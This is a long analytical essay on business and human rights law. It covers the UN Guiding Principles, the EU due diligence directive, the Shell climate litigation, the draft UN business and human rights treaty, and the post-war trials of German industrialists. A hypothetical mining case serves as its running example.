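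In 2011, the OECD took the human rights chapter of its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises almost word for word from the Guiding Principles. Every country that adheres to the OECD Guidelines has a complaint office, called a National Contact Point. Anyone can complain to this office about a multinational if the harm happened in an adhering country or the company is based in one. The office tries to mediate and publishes a final statement. Ruggie reports that human rights complaints rose sharply after 2011. The villagers could complain about Tarrow Mining in its home state, if that state adheres to the Guidelines, but the office could not order the company to pay them.

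The consensus on the Guiding Principles is weaker evidence of support than it appears, because agreeing required little of governments and companies. China and the United States could endorse the text because it gave them no new obligations, and they might not accept the same content as law.

Sally Wheeler, then a law professor at Queen's University Belfast, objects that the framework succeeds only if public opinion can effectively name and shame companies. The United Nations guide gives the example of a firm with very high human rights risks that has fewer than ten staff and trades minerals from a conflict area. Naming and shaming may work on a famous brand, but few consumers will have heard of such a firm. Its bank or its customers might put pressure on it, but only if they care about human rights themselves.

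The available figures suggest that most large companies do little of what the Guiding Principles recommend. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *2026 Benchmark Hub* (2026) covers 2,000 of the world's most influential companies. Fewer than 10 per cent assess human rights risks in their supply chains, the first step of due diligence, and fewer than 5 per cent pay a living wage.

The alliance also publishes the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, whose 2026 edition scores about 100 companies in clothing, car manufacturing, extractive industries, food and electronics. Business and Human Rights Centre's *What do three recent corporate human rights benchmarks tell us* (2026) reviews the results for American companies in this and two other benchmarks and finds "a concerning gap between policy and practice". The 2022 edition covered 129 companies in three industries. According to the World Benchmarking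 Alliance's *2022 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark shows some progress* (2022), fewer than 5 per cent of these companies involved affected people when addressing human rights risks. The samples differ too much for these findings to show a trend.

The benchmark also measures harm only indirectly. World Benchmarking Alliance (2024) explains that researchers drafted scores from what companies disclosed, and that each company could then comment and send further evidence. A company that harms people could therefore score too high if it presents itself well, and one that treats people well could score too low if it publishes little. Counting shootings or unpaid wages would be a better test. Even then, it would be hard to isolate the effect of the Guiding Principles because they apply to every company, leaving no comparison group.

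### How due diligence became law

France made due diligence compulsory in 2017 for companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. Its vigilance law requires them to publish and carry out a plan for preventing serious harm. Ruggie notes that people injured because a company had no effective plan can sue for damages.

Germany's supply chain act, as passed in 2021, gave a federal agency the power to inspect and fine companies. From 2024 the act covered companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany. But a breach did not in itself make a company liable to victims, who had to base their claims on other law.

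The European Union adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024 and cut it back before any company had to comply. Like the EU's anti-bribery directive, it binds companies only through national laws. According to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, the European Parliament approved the cuts on 16 December 2025, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, approved them on 24 February 2026. The cuts took effect on 18 March.

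Eubelius' *Omnibus I package* and JD Supra's *EU Sustainability Omnibus Published in the Official Journal* describe the main changes.

| | Directive of 2024 | After the cuts |
|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | More than 1,000 employees and €450 million turnover | More than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover |
| Non-EU companies covered | More than €450 million turnover in the EU | More than €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
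| Civil liability | Common EU rules | Left mainly to national law |
| Maximum fine | At least 5% of worldwide turnover | No more than 3% of worldwide turnover |
| Climate transition plan | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for national laws | July 2026 | July 2028 |

Companies must comply from 26 July 2029. The directive also covers some companies with franchising or licensing arrangements. According to the Business and Human Rights Centre, the Dutch research organisation SOMO counts 2,907 companies above the new thresholds. They belong to 1,447 corporate groups, a third of which are headquartered outside the EU. The changes reduced the directive's scope by 70 per cent.

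For victims, the loss of the common rules on civil liability may matter more than the higher thresholds. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I* (2026) explains that each member state now decides whether a company that breaks the due diligence rules can face civil claims. EU lawmakers also deleted the requirement to review how well the rules on liability and penalties work. If Tarrow Mining is large enough, a regulator could fine it for failing to examine the risks from its guards. Whether the villagers could recover damages for the same failure would depend on which country's law applied. Many smaller mining companies would have no duty under the directive, although the Guiding Principles still apply to them.

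### The Shell climate judgments

Courts can also give the Guiding Principles legal effect without a new statute. Milieudefensie, a Dutch environmental group, sued Shell in 2019 over its carbon emissions. Dutch law makes people and companies liable for breaching an unwritten standard of care. TRT World's *Hague court reverses major ruling against Shell, a blow to climate justice* (2024) reports that the group argued this standard required Shell to protect the rights to life and family life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

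In May 2021 the district court in The Hague ordered Shell to cut its emissions by 45 per cent from 2019 levels by 2030. The judges used the Guiding Principles to interpret the standard of care. They accepted that the Principles were not binding, but reasoned that wide endorsement made them a suitable guide to how a careful company behaves, whether or not Shell had committed itself to them. Because the responsibility to respect human rights extends to business relationships, the order also required Shell to make serious efforts to reduce the emissions of its suppliers and customers.

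An appeal court set the order aside in November 2024. Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Milieudefensie en Shell treffen elkaar bij Hoge Raad voor zitting Klimaatzaak* reports that the judges agreed that Shell has its own obligation to reduce emissions, but found too little agreement among climate scientists on the percentage an individual company should achieve. The Guiding Principles could not supply that percentage, because they advise companies to prevent harm they contribute to but do not explain how to divide a reduction among the thousands of companies that contribute to climate change.

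Milieudefensie appealed because it considers an obligation without a target too weak. Shell argues that a binding target would be ineffective and counterproductive, according to AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026).

Other European courts have disagreed about their role in setting companies' climate obligations. In May 2026 Germany's highest civil court ruled on climate claims against BMW and Mercedes-Benz and, according to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), did not accept that it had such a role. A month later, a Paris court ruled that TotalEnergies must account for the emissions produced when customers burn its oil and gas (Sarliève, *Courts Are Doing Their Part on Climate. But Is Anyone Else?*, 2026). The Dutch Supreme Court heard the Shell case on 22 May 2026, and Milieudefensie expects a ruling in the first half of 2027 (*Shell tries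 to muddy the waters in Climate Case Supreme Court appeal*, 2026).

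## The negotiations on a UN business and human rights treaty

On 26 June 2014, three years after it endorsed the Guiding Principles, the UN Human Rights Council voted to start negotiating a treaty on business and human rights. Resolution 26/9 created a working group that any state may join. Its mandate is to draft a legally binding instrument on "transnational corporations and other business enterprises" in international human rights law (UN, 2020).

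The Council had endorsed the Guiding Principles without a vote, but Resolution 26/9 passed with the support of only 20 of the 47 members, with 14 against and 13 abstaining. South Africa, which had sponsored it with Ecuador, voted in favour, as did China, India, Indonesia, Kenya and Russia. The United States, Japan, South Korea and all nine EU states then on the Council voted against, and Brazil, Mexico and Saudi Arabia abstained. Most of the large home states of multinationals were therefore opposed from the start, although China, which already had many multinationals, was an exception.

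A footnote to the resolution has caused trouble ever since. It defines "other business enterprises" as those whose operations have a transnational character and excludes local businesses registered under domestic law.

### From duties on companies to duties on states

In September 2017, after two sessions of general discussion, the group's Ecuadorian chair published a paper of "elements" for the treaty. It listed separate obligations for states and companies. Companies were to respect human rights wherever they operated and throughout their supply chains, prevent harm and provide redress. The paper also raised the possibility of an international court for companies. If states had adopted this plan, Tarrow Local would have owed the villagers a duty under the treaty itself.

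The operative articles of the first full draft, published in July 2018, instead placed the duties on states, which would have to regulate companies, make them liable and open their courts to victims. In the terms used for the Anti-Bribery Convention, this was a move from the direct method to the indirect one. The drafts of 2019, 2020, 2021 and 2023 kept this design.

The change fits Vázquez's prediction that states would resist direct duties backed by real enforcement. It also removed business federations' main legal objection to the Norms, which was that only states have human rights obligations. But it did not win over the governments that had voted against the resolution, so they must have had other objections too.

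States are now negotiating from the July 2023 draft. The UN's *Updated draft legally binding instrument (version in track changes)* (2023) shows that draft's provisions alongside their earlier wording. A later compilation, the UN's *Updated draft legally binding instrument*, includes the amendments that governments have proposed to the preamble and the first eleven articles. It runs to more than seventy pages, with ten or more competing versions of some clauses.

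### Which companies the treaty would cover

Article 3 of the 2023 draft applies to all business activities, whether or not they cross a border. States may set lighter preventive duties for smaller firms. China, Cuba, Ghana, Indonesia, Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and several others proposed limiting the treaty to transnational companies. Chile, Mexico, Panama, Peru and the United States supported the wider scope.

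States were still arguing about this in October 2026. According to *Menschenrechte in der Wirtschaft*, a report on that month's session in the German newspaper taz, South Africa's main reason for wanting the narrower scope is that foreign mining and commodity companies took their profits out of many poorer countries and left environmental damage behind. Some governments also fear that if every company has duties, large corporations will push responsibility down to their suppliers. Taz reports that China and the Gulf states want to shield their state-owned companies from duties under international law.

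Brazil, Britain, Costa Rica, Iceland, Uruguay and the EU want the treaty to cover every company. They argue that anything less would leave gaps in human rights protection and distort competition between firms that have duties and those that do not.

The case for the wider scope is better from the victims' point of view. Victims suffer the same harm whoever owns the company, and Ruggie had evidence that domestic and state-owned firms are often worse offenders than well-known multinationals. The worry about suppliers is reasonable, but it concerns how the treaty divides liability between buyers and suppliers, and a treaty can bind both. The narrower scope would also only partly protect state-owned companies, since a Chinese state company with a mine in Africa is transnational on any definition.

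Under Article 1.5, a business activity is transnational if it takes place in more than one state, if a significant part of its direction or control takes place in another state, or if it has a significant effect there. The Tarrow mine qualifies, since Tarrow Mining directs it from abroad. A mine owned by a local family would probably fall outside a treaty with the narrower scope, even if its guards shot eleven people.

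Bolivia, China, Cuba, Egypt, Iran and Pakistan would go further and write the 2014 footnote into the treaty. This could defeat their own purpose, because multinationals usually operate through subsidiaries that they register in the host state. Tarrow Local is one such subsidiary, and its lawyers could argue that it is a local business that the treaty does not cover. A court might well reject the argument because a foreign parent controls the company, but careful drafters would settle the point in the text.

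### Prevention and liability

Article 6 would require states to regulate companies within their territory, jurisdiction or control. States would have to make human rights due diligence a legal requirement, including regular published impact assessments and consultation with people a project might harm. The home state would therefore need a statute requiring Tarrow Mining to examine the risk from armed guards.

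Several governments want looser wording. The United States proposed that states "should take steps" to regulate companies, where the draft has "shall". Morocco proposed that states act progressively and within their existing resources. Either change would make it hard to prove that a government had broken the treaty, because almost any government can point to some step it has taken.

Article 8 requires each state to set up a "comprehensive and adequate system" of liability for human rights abuses that arise from a company's activities or business relationships. As in the anti-corruption treaties, the liability may be criminal, civil or administrative, subject to the state's own legal principles. A company's liability must not depend on finding an individual liable first. This rule would help the villagers if nobody could establish which guard fired which shot.

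The draft is less clear about Tarrow Mining. The villagers need a rule that makes a parent company pay for what its subsidiary did, and the 2021 draft came close to one. It required states to make a company liable for failing to prevent abuse by another company with which it had a business relationship. The liability arose in two situations:

- The company controlled, managed or supervised the other one, or the activity that caused the harm.
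- The company should have foreseen the risk of abuse but did not take adequate measures to prevent it.

The first situation applies to Tarrow Mining, which owns all the shares in Tarrow Local. The second could apply to a copper buyer that knew about earlier shootings at the mine and kept buying without doing anything about them.

The 2023 draft moved this idea out of the liability article. Article 6.5 now requires states to ensure that companies take appropriate steps to prevent abuse by third parties they control, manage or supervise, "including through the imposition of a legal duty" in appropriate cases. The draft also dropped the foreseeability test. A state could comply by letting a regulator fine Tarrow Mining for poor supervision, without giving the villagers a claim for damages. They would have to base a claim on Article 8, whose general wording leaves much of the detail to national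 law.

The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Key concerns with Intergovt. Working Group updated draft on Legally Binding Treaty* reproduces a statement about the change by the Global Campaign, an alliance of unions, social movements and other organisations. The alliance complained that the chair had exceeded his mandate, and that important provisions had been weakened or had "inexplicably disappeared" although no delegation had asked for this.

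Ghana, Palestine and South Africa have proposed a replacement that would make a parent, a subsidiary and any other business in the value chain jointly and severally liable for abuses "in which they are involved". Under joint and several liability, the villagers could collect the whole sum from any one of the companies, which would solve the problem of a subsidiary that owns only a pit and some trucks. But the amendment does not define "involved". Under the Guiding Principles, a cable manufacturer that merely buys the mine's copper has no responsibility to provide a remedy. The amendment might make it pay the whole sum, and governments with large manufacturing industries are unlikely to accept that.

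In October 2025 the current chair, the Ecuadorian diplomat Marcelo Vázquez Bermúdez, suggested new wording for parts of Articles 4 to 11. According to *Analysis of the Chair-Rapporteur’s proposed reformulations of selected provisions* (2026), by the campaigning organisation the International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), his version of Article 8.3 would require liability both for causing an abuse and for contributing to one. FIDH welcomed this because the 2023 wording lists only conspiring in an abuse and various ways of assisting it.

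FIDH was less happy with the chair's version of Article 8.1, which refers to abuses arising from a company's "own actions or omissions". It thinks judges could read this as requiring direct causation, which would let companies that only contributed to an abuse escape liability. A parent company like Tarrow Mining would be less likely to escape, because refusing to pay for the guards' training would be its own omission. FIDH also wants states to punish companies that neglect due diligence even when nobody is harmed, much as safety inspectors can fine a factory for missing fire exits before there is a fire.

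### Where victims could sue

Article 9 lists the states whose courts must be able to hear a case. They are the states where the abuse took place, where the victim suffered the harm and where the company that committed the abuse is domiciled, and, in civil cases, the victim's state of nationality or residence. A company is domiciled where it is registered, but also where it has its central management, principal assets or principal place of business.

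Under the first, second and fourth grounds, the villagers could sue only in the host state. The third could let them sue in the home state, but only if Tarrow Mining itself committed an abuse. The draft defines an abuse as an act or omission connected with business activities that "results in" harm to someone's rights. The villagers' lawyers would argue that the parent company's failure to supervise the guards fits this definition. The company's lawyers would reply that the harm resulted from the shots, which someone else fired.

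FIDH sees a related flaw in the first ground. If the abuse is the act that results in the harm, it takes place where the guard fires, so a boardroom decision made elsewhere does not count. FIDH would add the places where a company contributed to the harm or failed to carry out due diligence. That seems sensible, since a parent company's decisions are usually what a home-state court can best investigate.

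Even a court with jurisdiction may decline a case under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*. The 2023 draft requires judges to respect victims' rights in this decision, but it does not forbid them to decline the case. Egypt, Palestine and South Africa proposed that courts should not use the doctrine unless an adequate alternative forum would probably provide a timely, fair and impartial remedy. Under that proposal, the villagers could argue in the home state that the host state's courts did not meet this standard.

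A "forum of necessity" is a court that may hear a case it would not normally have power over, because the victim has nowhere else to bring it. The 2021 draft included such a rule, but the 2023 draft left it out. Mexico and Palestine want to restore it. Under their proposals, a court could hear a claim against a foreign company if no other effective court would guarantee a fair process and the claim had some connection with the country. The presence of the victim or the company's assets there would be enough. For a connection based on the company's business, Palestine would require a "substantial activity" in the country, whereas Mexico would accept "some activity".

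Suppose one of the wounded villagers flees to a third country where Tarrow Mining owns a warehouse full of copper, which a court could seize. If the home state has not joined the treaty and the host state's judges take orders from the government, this rule may be the villager's only route to a judgment. The chair's October 2025 wording also included a forum of necessity, but FIDH points out that it would apply only where no other court was available. FIDH wants the rule to cover countries that have courts but no fair trials, where most of the cases that matter probably arise.

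Jurisdiction remains one of the main obstacles. taz reports that in October 2026 governments still disagreed about whether victims should be able to sue in the country of a company's headquarters or only where the harm occurred. Article 14 requires parties to respect one another's sovereign equality and territorial integrity, which gives some reassurance to governments worried about interference.

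### Investment treaties

Suppose the host state joins the treaty and, after the shooting, withdraws Tarrow Local's licence. Tarrow Mining might bring a claim under an investment treaty between the two countries, arguing that the host state had destroyed its investment. The government would then have promised to protect the villagers under one treaty and the company under another.

Article 14.5 of the draft would require states to interpret and apply existing agreements, including trade and investment agreements, in ways that do not restrict their capacity to meet their human rights obligations. This would help where an investment treaty is vague. For example, an arbitrator deciding whether the host state gave the company "fair" treatment could consider that the state was responding to a shooting. But if the investment treaty plainly required compensation for the loss of a licence, interpretation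 could not remove that requirement.

Some governments want a stronger rule. Palestine proposed a preamble paragraph affirming the "primacy" of human rights obligations over conflicting provisions in investment agreements. Brazil, Colombia and Honduras supported a related proposal, but Panama could not support either one. Even a rule of primacy would not bind a home state that stayed out of the treaty, so its investment treaty with the host state would remain in force as written. In October 2026, states were still arguing about which treaty should prevail, according to taz.

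### A committee that reviews states

Article 15 would create a committee of 12 experts, with six more once another 60 states had joined. Each party would report to it within a year of joining and every four years after that. The committee could comment on the reports, make recommendations and publish its interpretation of the treaty.

Under the draft, the villagers could not bring a complaint to the committee, which would have no authority over companies. It would review only governments, as the OECD's Working Group on Bribery does, but unlike that group it would be made up of independent experts. States could later add a protocol with a complaints procedure, as they have done for several human rights treaties, and each state could choose whether to join the protocol.

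The same article provides for an international fund to give victims legal and financial aid. This could help the villagers more than the committee would, since suing in another country is expensive. But the draft leaves the deadline for setting up the fund blank, and states would contribute only "within their available resources".

### "Responsibility" or "obligation"

Direct duties for companies are still an issue in the negotiations. The preamble of the 2023 draft says that companies have a "responsibility" to respect human rights, the word that the Guiding Principles use for something less than a legal duty. Some governments want the treaty to say "obligation". The UN compilation shows the same disagreement in several places.

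| Provision | 2023 draft | Proposed change | Supporters include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble, paragraph 12 | Companies have a "responsibility" to respect human rights | "Obligation" | Brazil, China, Colombia, Cuba, Egypt, South Africa |
| Preamble, paragraph 19 | The treaty is to clarify companies' "responsibilities" | "Obligations" | Cuba |
| Article 2, on the treaty's purpose | The treaty is to clarify and ensure respect for companies' "responsibilities" | "Obligations" | Brazil, Colombia, Cuba, Egypt |
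| New paragraph in the preamble | None | Transnational companies have obligations under human rights law that exist independently of national law | Cameroon, Colombia, Ghana |
| New paragraph in Article 6 | None | Transnational companies "shall be bound by their obligations under this Treaty" | Ghana |

Panama and Peru asked to keep "responsibility" in the preamble, and the United States asked to keep it in Article 2. Britain proposed to add that the responsibility is the one set out in the Guiding Principles, which would confirm that it is not a legal duty. China was inconsistent, supporting "obligation" in paragraph 12 but leaving "responsibilities" in its own amendment to Article 2. Many governments that want obligations also want the treaty to cover only transnational companies, so the direct duties they propose would not apply to most of their domestic firms.

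A preamble sets out a treaty's background and aims. Under the Vienna Convention, judges use it to interpret the articles, but it does not normally create duties by itself. If "obligation" replaced "responsibility" in paragraph 12 and nothing else changed, the villagers would still need a national law to sue Tarrow Local, and no international body could decide whether the company had met its obligation.

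The change could also affect customary law. The *Kiobel* majority found no customary norm of corporate liability. If many states approved a preamble that referred to companies' obligations, that would be some evidence that states accept such a norm. The evidence would be stronger if home states were among them. This may explain why governments argue so hard over one word in a text that would not itself bind anyone.

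Ghana's paragraph goes furthest because it would be in an operative article. But most of it is circular, since it binds companies to their obligations under the treaty, and the other articles place obligations on states. The one new duty it adds is that transnational companies must not obstruct states implementing the treaty. A company that bribed officials to block a due diligence law would breach that duty directly. The draft has no procedure for enforcing this duty, so a court or regulator would need power from another source.

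### What business and campaigners want

The shift to state duties has not led business organisations to support the treaty. *Stiltje i FN-processen om globalt företagsansvar*, a Swedish report on the October 2025 session published by Miljö & Utveckling, says that the US Council for International Business criticised the negotiations for lacking transparency and failing to work with companies. The International Organisation of Employers, which had campaigned against the Norms, called for a fresh start. These objections concern procedure, but starting again after eleven years would also benefit anyone who wanted no treaty.

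Campaigners say that voluntary standards have failed. Dera (2025), in *Holding the line on corporate accountability*, writes that African communities affected by oil spills, mining pollution and land grabs have learned that voluntary commitments rarely bring justice. ABC Color's *Alto comisionado de la ONU reclama que se obligue a empresas* (2026) reports that Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, made a similar case in November 2026 when he called for a binding treaty. He cited OECD figures showing that nearly 70 per cent of large companies publicly commit to responsible conduct, but only 10 per cent promise to remedy human rights harm they may cause.

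The second figure supports the campaigners' point that companies seldom pay voluntarily, but it does not show that this treaty would make them pay. That would depend on the liability rules each state adopted.

Dera also argues that the weakening of the EU's due diligence directive shows why regional laws cannot replace a global treaty. This argument is only partly convincing, because a treaty that works through national statutes gives lobbyists a chance to weaken each statute, just as they weakened the directive. The treaty would still set a minimum that governments could not go below without breaking international law. Dera says the treaty would impose duties "on corporations and states alike". Many campaigners want this, and the 2017 paper proposed it, but the current articles do not do it.

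Campaigners therefore face an awkward choice about how much to give up, since any treaty that the main home states ratify will contain a good deal of political compromise. Global Campaign's *Document of Analysis of the Updated Draft Legally Binding Instrument* (2024), written on behalf of 260 organisations, sought amendments to Articles 4 to 9. Franciscans International, a Catholic group, reports in *UN prepares to continue negotiations on new treaty for transnational corporations* a general perception that the process may end in 2027, but insists that it must not end with a treaty weakened by political compromise.

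### The American departure and the European mandate

The UN compilation contains American amendments to almost every part of the text. Those to Articles 4 to 11 date from December 2024, when states debated these articles in the last weeks of Joe Biden's presidency. By October 2026 the United States had left the negotiations completely, according to taz, but its amendments remain in the compilation.

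The EU has attended the talks without formally negotiating. Its member states have passed much of the relevant law jointly, including rules on due diligence and on which courts can hear cross-border lawsuits. The European Commission must therefore negotiate for them on those subjects, which requires a mandate from their governments. Individual member states still speak at the talks, and France has proposed adding a reference to a clean and healthy environment.

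According to taz, a draft mandate has reportedly existed for months. A Commission spokesperson told the newspaper that the EU takes part constructively. Celia Sudhoff of Global Policy Forum Europe, a campaigning organisation that followed the talks, considers the EU's conduct unfair. She said some governments her organisation disagrees with are at least present and negotiating openly.

These absences affect how much the treaty could help victims. If most of its parties were host states, victims would have to rely mainly on those states' courts, which are often unreliable, and the rules for courts in a company's home state would help few people. A forum of necessity would become more valuable, since it could reach a company's assets in any country that had joined. The EU's participation would change this considerably, because many large companies are based there and many others own property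 there.

### The sessions of 2025 and 2026

The working group held its eleventh session from 20 to 24 October 2025. Sixty-three states took part, about a third of the UN's members, according to the session report cited in *11th Session of the Open-Ended Intergovernmental Working Group on Transnational Corporations* (2025) by CIDSE, a network of Catholic development organisations. *UN negotiations caught between corporate lobby and the struggle for global justice* (Sudhoff, 2025) gives the same number. States worked through Articles 12 to 24, which cover cooperation between governments, other treaties, the committee and the final clauses.

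Governments made less progress on the chair's rewording of the earlier articles. The chair had made thirteen suggestions, according to ESCR-Net's *UN treaty on business and human rights*, but they had appeared only days before the session. Governments offered general comments and asked for more time, so the chair invited written submissions by 1 February 2026 and planned three consultations before the next session.

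Observers disagreed about what the week had achieved. CIDSE called it a significant advance and pointed to governments that had joined or returned to the talks. Miljö & Utveckling reported that the session ended without clear results and that several observers thought the process had stagnated. The attendance is better documented than the stagnation, but attendance alone does not mean that governments moved closer to agreement.

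The third of the 2026 consultations took place in May. In a joint statement at that consultation, Franciscans International (2026) and other campaigners welcomed the states that had taken part and said the negotiations had reached "a decisive moment". The twelfth session followed from 12 to 16 October 2026, according to the UN's *Session Program*. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Intergovernmental working group sessions* lists it a week later, but the UN's timetable is more authoritative.

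taz reports that the only result of that session was a new timetable, under which the next draft is due in February 2027. Governments argued about scope, jurisdiction, investment treaties and whether the treaty should expressly cover environmental damage. Qatar and Saudi Arabia, which have recently become more active in the negotiations, want to leave environmental damage out. They also do not want the treaty to interfere with national legislation, a demand that is hard to reconcile with a text that works almost entirely by requiring states to pass laws.

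Meanwhile, some governments are acting without a treaty. taz names nine countries that started work on laws about human rights in supply chains in 2025 and 2026, among them Brazil, India, Indonesia, South Korea and Switzerland. Such laws could make the treaty easier to accept, because a government that already requires due diligence gives up little by promising to require it. They could also weaken the case for a treaty if enough countries adopt them. Sudhoff would not predict when the negotiations might end, and the draft does not yet specify how many ratifications are needed to bring the treaty into force.

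## Industrialists on trial, from Nuremberg to the Rome Statute

The draft treaty lets each state decide whether a company's liability should be criminal. After 1945 the Allies prosecuted the men who had run German companies, and lawyers still disagree about whether the Allies also punished a company. The *Kiobel* majority and Posner drew opposite conclusions from this history.

### The courts and their law

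The United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union agreed in August 1945 to set up the International Military Tribunal, which tried leading Nazis at Nuremberg. Prosecutors wanted the arms manufacturer Gustav Krupp among them, but illness and dementia left him unfit to stand trial, according to Lindner's *A History of the I.G. Farben Trial*. The Allies planned a second international trial for his son Alfried and managers of the chemical company IG Farben, but it never took place. Instead, the occupying powers tried industrialists in their own separate courts.

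The Control Council, through which the four powers jointly governed Germany, enacted Law No. 10 in December 1945. It defined crimes against peace, war crimes and crimes against humanity for the whole country. American judges applied it at Nuremberg in twelve further trials, three of them against industrialists. A tribunal in the French zone used it to convict the steelmaker Hermann Röchling. British military courts relied on the older laws of war, including the Hague Regulations of 1907, which protect life and property in occupied territory.

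| Case | Court | Accused | Convicted | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zyklon B (1946) | British, Hamburg | 3 | 2 | Death |
| Flick (1947) | American, Nuremberg | 6 | 3 | 2½ to 7 years |
| IG Farben (1947–48) | American, Nuremberg | 23 | 13 | 1½ to 8 years |
| Krupp (1947–48) | American, Nuremberg | 12 | 11 | Almost 3 to 12 years; Alfried Krupp also forfeited all his property |

How international these courts were is debatable. The law report *The Zyklon B Case* bases British jurisdiction primarily on the Allies' assumption of supreme authority in Germany, which made them the local sovereigns. On that view, the court in Hamburg was closer to a German court under Allied control. But the report also cites the right of every state to punish war criminals. The American judges insisted that plunder had been a crime under international law before the Allies wrote any new statute.

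### Selling poison gas to the SS

Bruno Tesch owned a Hamburg firm that was the exclusive agent east of the Elbe for Zyklon B, a prussic acid product for killing lice and other vermin. The British prosecuted him, his deputy Karl Weinbacher and his senior technician Joachim Drosihn for supplying it to concentration camps "well knowing" that the SS would use it to kill Allied nationals. According to the prosecutor, deliveries to Auschwitz had reached nearly two tons a month by early 1944.

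All three men denied knowing about the killings. A former bookkeeper testified that in 1942 he had read Tesch's report of a meeting with army leaders. In it, Tesch proposed killing Jews with gas in a closed space, as his firm killed vermin. The bookkeeper said he had made a note of this but burned it the next day on a friend's advice. A stenographer remembered Tesch telling her that the gas was being used on people.

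The evidence against Weinbacher was less direct. The judge advocate, a lawyer who advised the officers trying the case, told them that the prosecution relied mainly on the general conditions in the firm. Weinbacher ran the firm while Tesch was travelling, up to 200 days a year, and earned a commission on its profits. The court convicted Tesch and Weinbacher, and both were hanged. It acquitted Drosihn after the judge advocate advised that knowledge alone could not make him guilty if he had no power to influence or stop the deliveries.

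Neither Tesch nor Weinbacher argued at trial that the SS had forced him to sell, a defence that would have been hard to reconcile with a claim of ignorance. Their lawyers mentioned pressure from the SS only after the verdict, when they asked for lighter sentences.

Two years later, American judges acquitted all the defendants on a charge involving the same gas. US Military Tribunal Nuremberg's *The IG Farben Trial* (1948) explains that Farben owned 42.5 per cent of Degesch, a company that supplied Zyklon B to the SS, and that three of the accused sat on Degesch's board. But the board seldom met and had little influence on management, and even a director who knew of large shipments to the camps might have thought they were for delousing. The manager of Degesch said he learned of the killings in 1943, was threatened with death if he told anyone, and kept the secret.

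The two courts applied similar tests to different evidence, each asking what particular men knew and whether they had any control over the sales. Neither had to decide whether a company could know something that no single director could be shown to have known.

### Forced labour and the defence of necessity

Necessity excuses someone who commits a crime because he has no real choice, for example under threat of death. The International Military Tribunal's test was whether "moral choice was in fact possible". Most of the industrialists who had used forced labour argued that they had no such choice, since the state set their production quotas, assigned their workers and threatened to put anyone who refused in a concentration camp.

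Friedrich Flick controlled a large coal and steel group. The Americans charged him and five associates with using forced labour and plundering occupied countries, among other crimes. On the labour charge, the judges accepted the defence of necessity for four of the six. They rejected it for Flick and Bernhard Weiss because Weiss, with Flick's approval, had sought to build more freight cars than the government required and had obtained Russian prisoners of war for the work. Flick received a seven-year prison sentence, partly for taking over a French steelworks and for giving money to the SS.

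The judges in the Farben case drew on these and other judgments to rule that a businessman could not plead necessity if he was responsible for the order he obeyed, went beyond it, or acted on his own initiative. On that basis, they acquitted plant managers who had used the workers the labour office sent them, but convicted those responsible for the company's factory at Auschwitz.

Farben chose Auschwitz in 1941 as the site for a synthetic rubber and fuel plant, partly for its coal, water and distance from Allied bombers. The planners also expected to use prisoners from the nearby concentration camp. By October 1941 the camp had provided 1,300 of the 2,700 men on the site. In the first winter, many prisoners became too weak to work, and the SS sent large numbers of them to the gas chambers at Birkenau. In 1942 Farben paid for a separate camp, Monowitz, across the road from the site. It also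 gave the prisoners hot soup at noon, and the judges accepted that it had not deliberately pursued an inhumane policy. But they found that its officials had sought out forced labour, and convicted five men. Otto Ambros, who had recommended the site, and Walter Dürrfeld, who ran the construction, received the longest sentences, eight years each.

Judge Paul Hebert dissented and would have convicted every defendant on the labour charge except three who had not sat on the managing board. He thought the threats had not caused the managers' conduct, "because their will coincided with the governmental solution". The managers needed workers, and the state offered them. The Krupp judges rejected the necessity defence for a similar reason, holding that a threat does not excuse someone who wanted to do the act anyway. They also thought that the fear of losing a factory could not justify enslaving people.

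Hebert's reasoning is more convincing than his colleagues'. They had some evidence that Hitler would have welcomed a chance to make an example of a Farben leader, but they inferred compulsion mostly from general conditions under the dictatorship. A defence based on lack of choice should require proof that the accused acted because of the threat.

### Plunder, and how the sentences ended

Nine of the thirteen Farben convictions included plunder. On 7 September 1939, six days after Germany invaded Poland, board member Georg von Schnitzler sent a telegram about four Polish dye factories that he expected to come under German control. He then asked the government to let Farben manage three of them, and in November 1941 he signed the contract to buy one. In France, he helped force the dye industry to give Farben 51 per cent of a new joint company, partly by having officials withhold raw materials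 from French factories.

The charges against Krupp managers were similar. According to the United Nations War Crimes Commission's *Law Reports of Trials of War Criminals, Volume X* (1949), they included taking machines from French and Dutch factories and using prisoners of war, foreign civilians and camp inmates to make arms. Judges acquitted all the Farben and Krupp defendants of crimes against peace.

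Few of those sentenced to prison served their full terms. Flick left prison in 1950. In January 1951 the American High Commissioner, John McCloy, reduced the Krupp sentences and cancelled the forfeiture, so Alfried Krupp regained his freedom and his company. The last Farben prisoners were also free by the end of that year. In 1956 Fritz ter Meer, convicted of both plunder and forced labour, became chairman of the supervisory board of Bayer, one of Farben's successors. The releases did not overturn the verdicts and so did not change the law, but they showed executives that the punishment for such crimes could be a few years in prison.

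### Did Nuremberg punish a company?

No company was a defendant in any of these trials. The claim that Nuremberg established corporate liability therefore relies on the Farben judgment and on what the Allies did to Farben's property. It can be set out in three steps:

1. The judges wrote that international law forbids private individuals, "including juristic persons", to exploit a military occupation by taking property against the owner's will. Juristic persons are legal persons such as companies.
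2. They found beyond reasonable doubt that offences against property "were committed by Farben".
3. The Allies seized everything Farben owned in Germany.

Steps 1 and 2 are good evidence that the judges thought the Hague Regulations bound companies. The finding about the company was also part of their reasoning about the executives. They first concluded that Farben's acquisitions broke the Regulations, and then held that anyone who knowingly took part in them was criminally responsible, so the executives' responsibility depended on the acquisitions being unlawful.

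However, in the same judgment, the Nuremberg military tribunal wrote that "the corporate defendant, Farben, is not before the bar of this Tribunal" and could not be punished there. The judges had used its name to describe "the instrumentality of cohesion" through which people acted. On this reading, "Farben plundered Poland" is shorthand for what its managers did. But that does not fully explain step 1, where the judges mention companies alongside individuals when stating what the law forbids.

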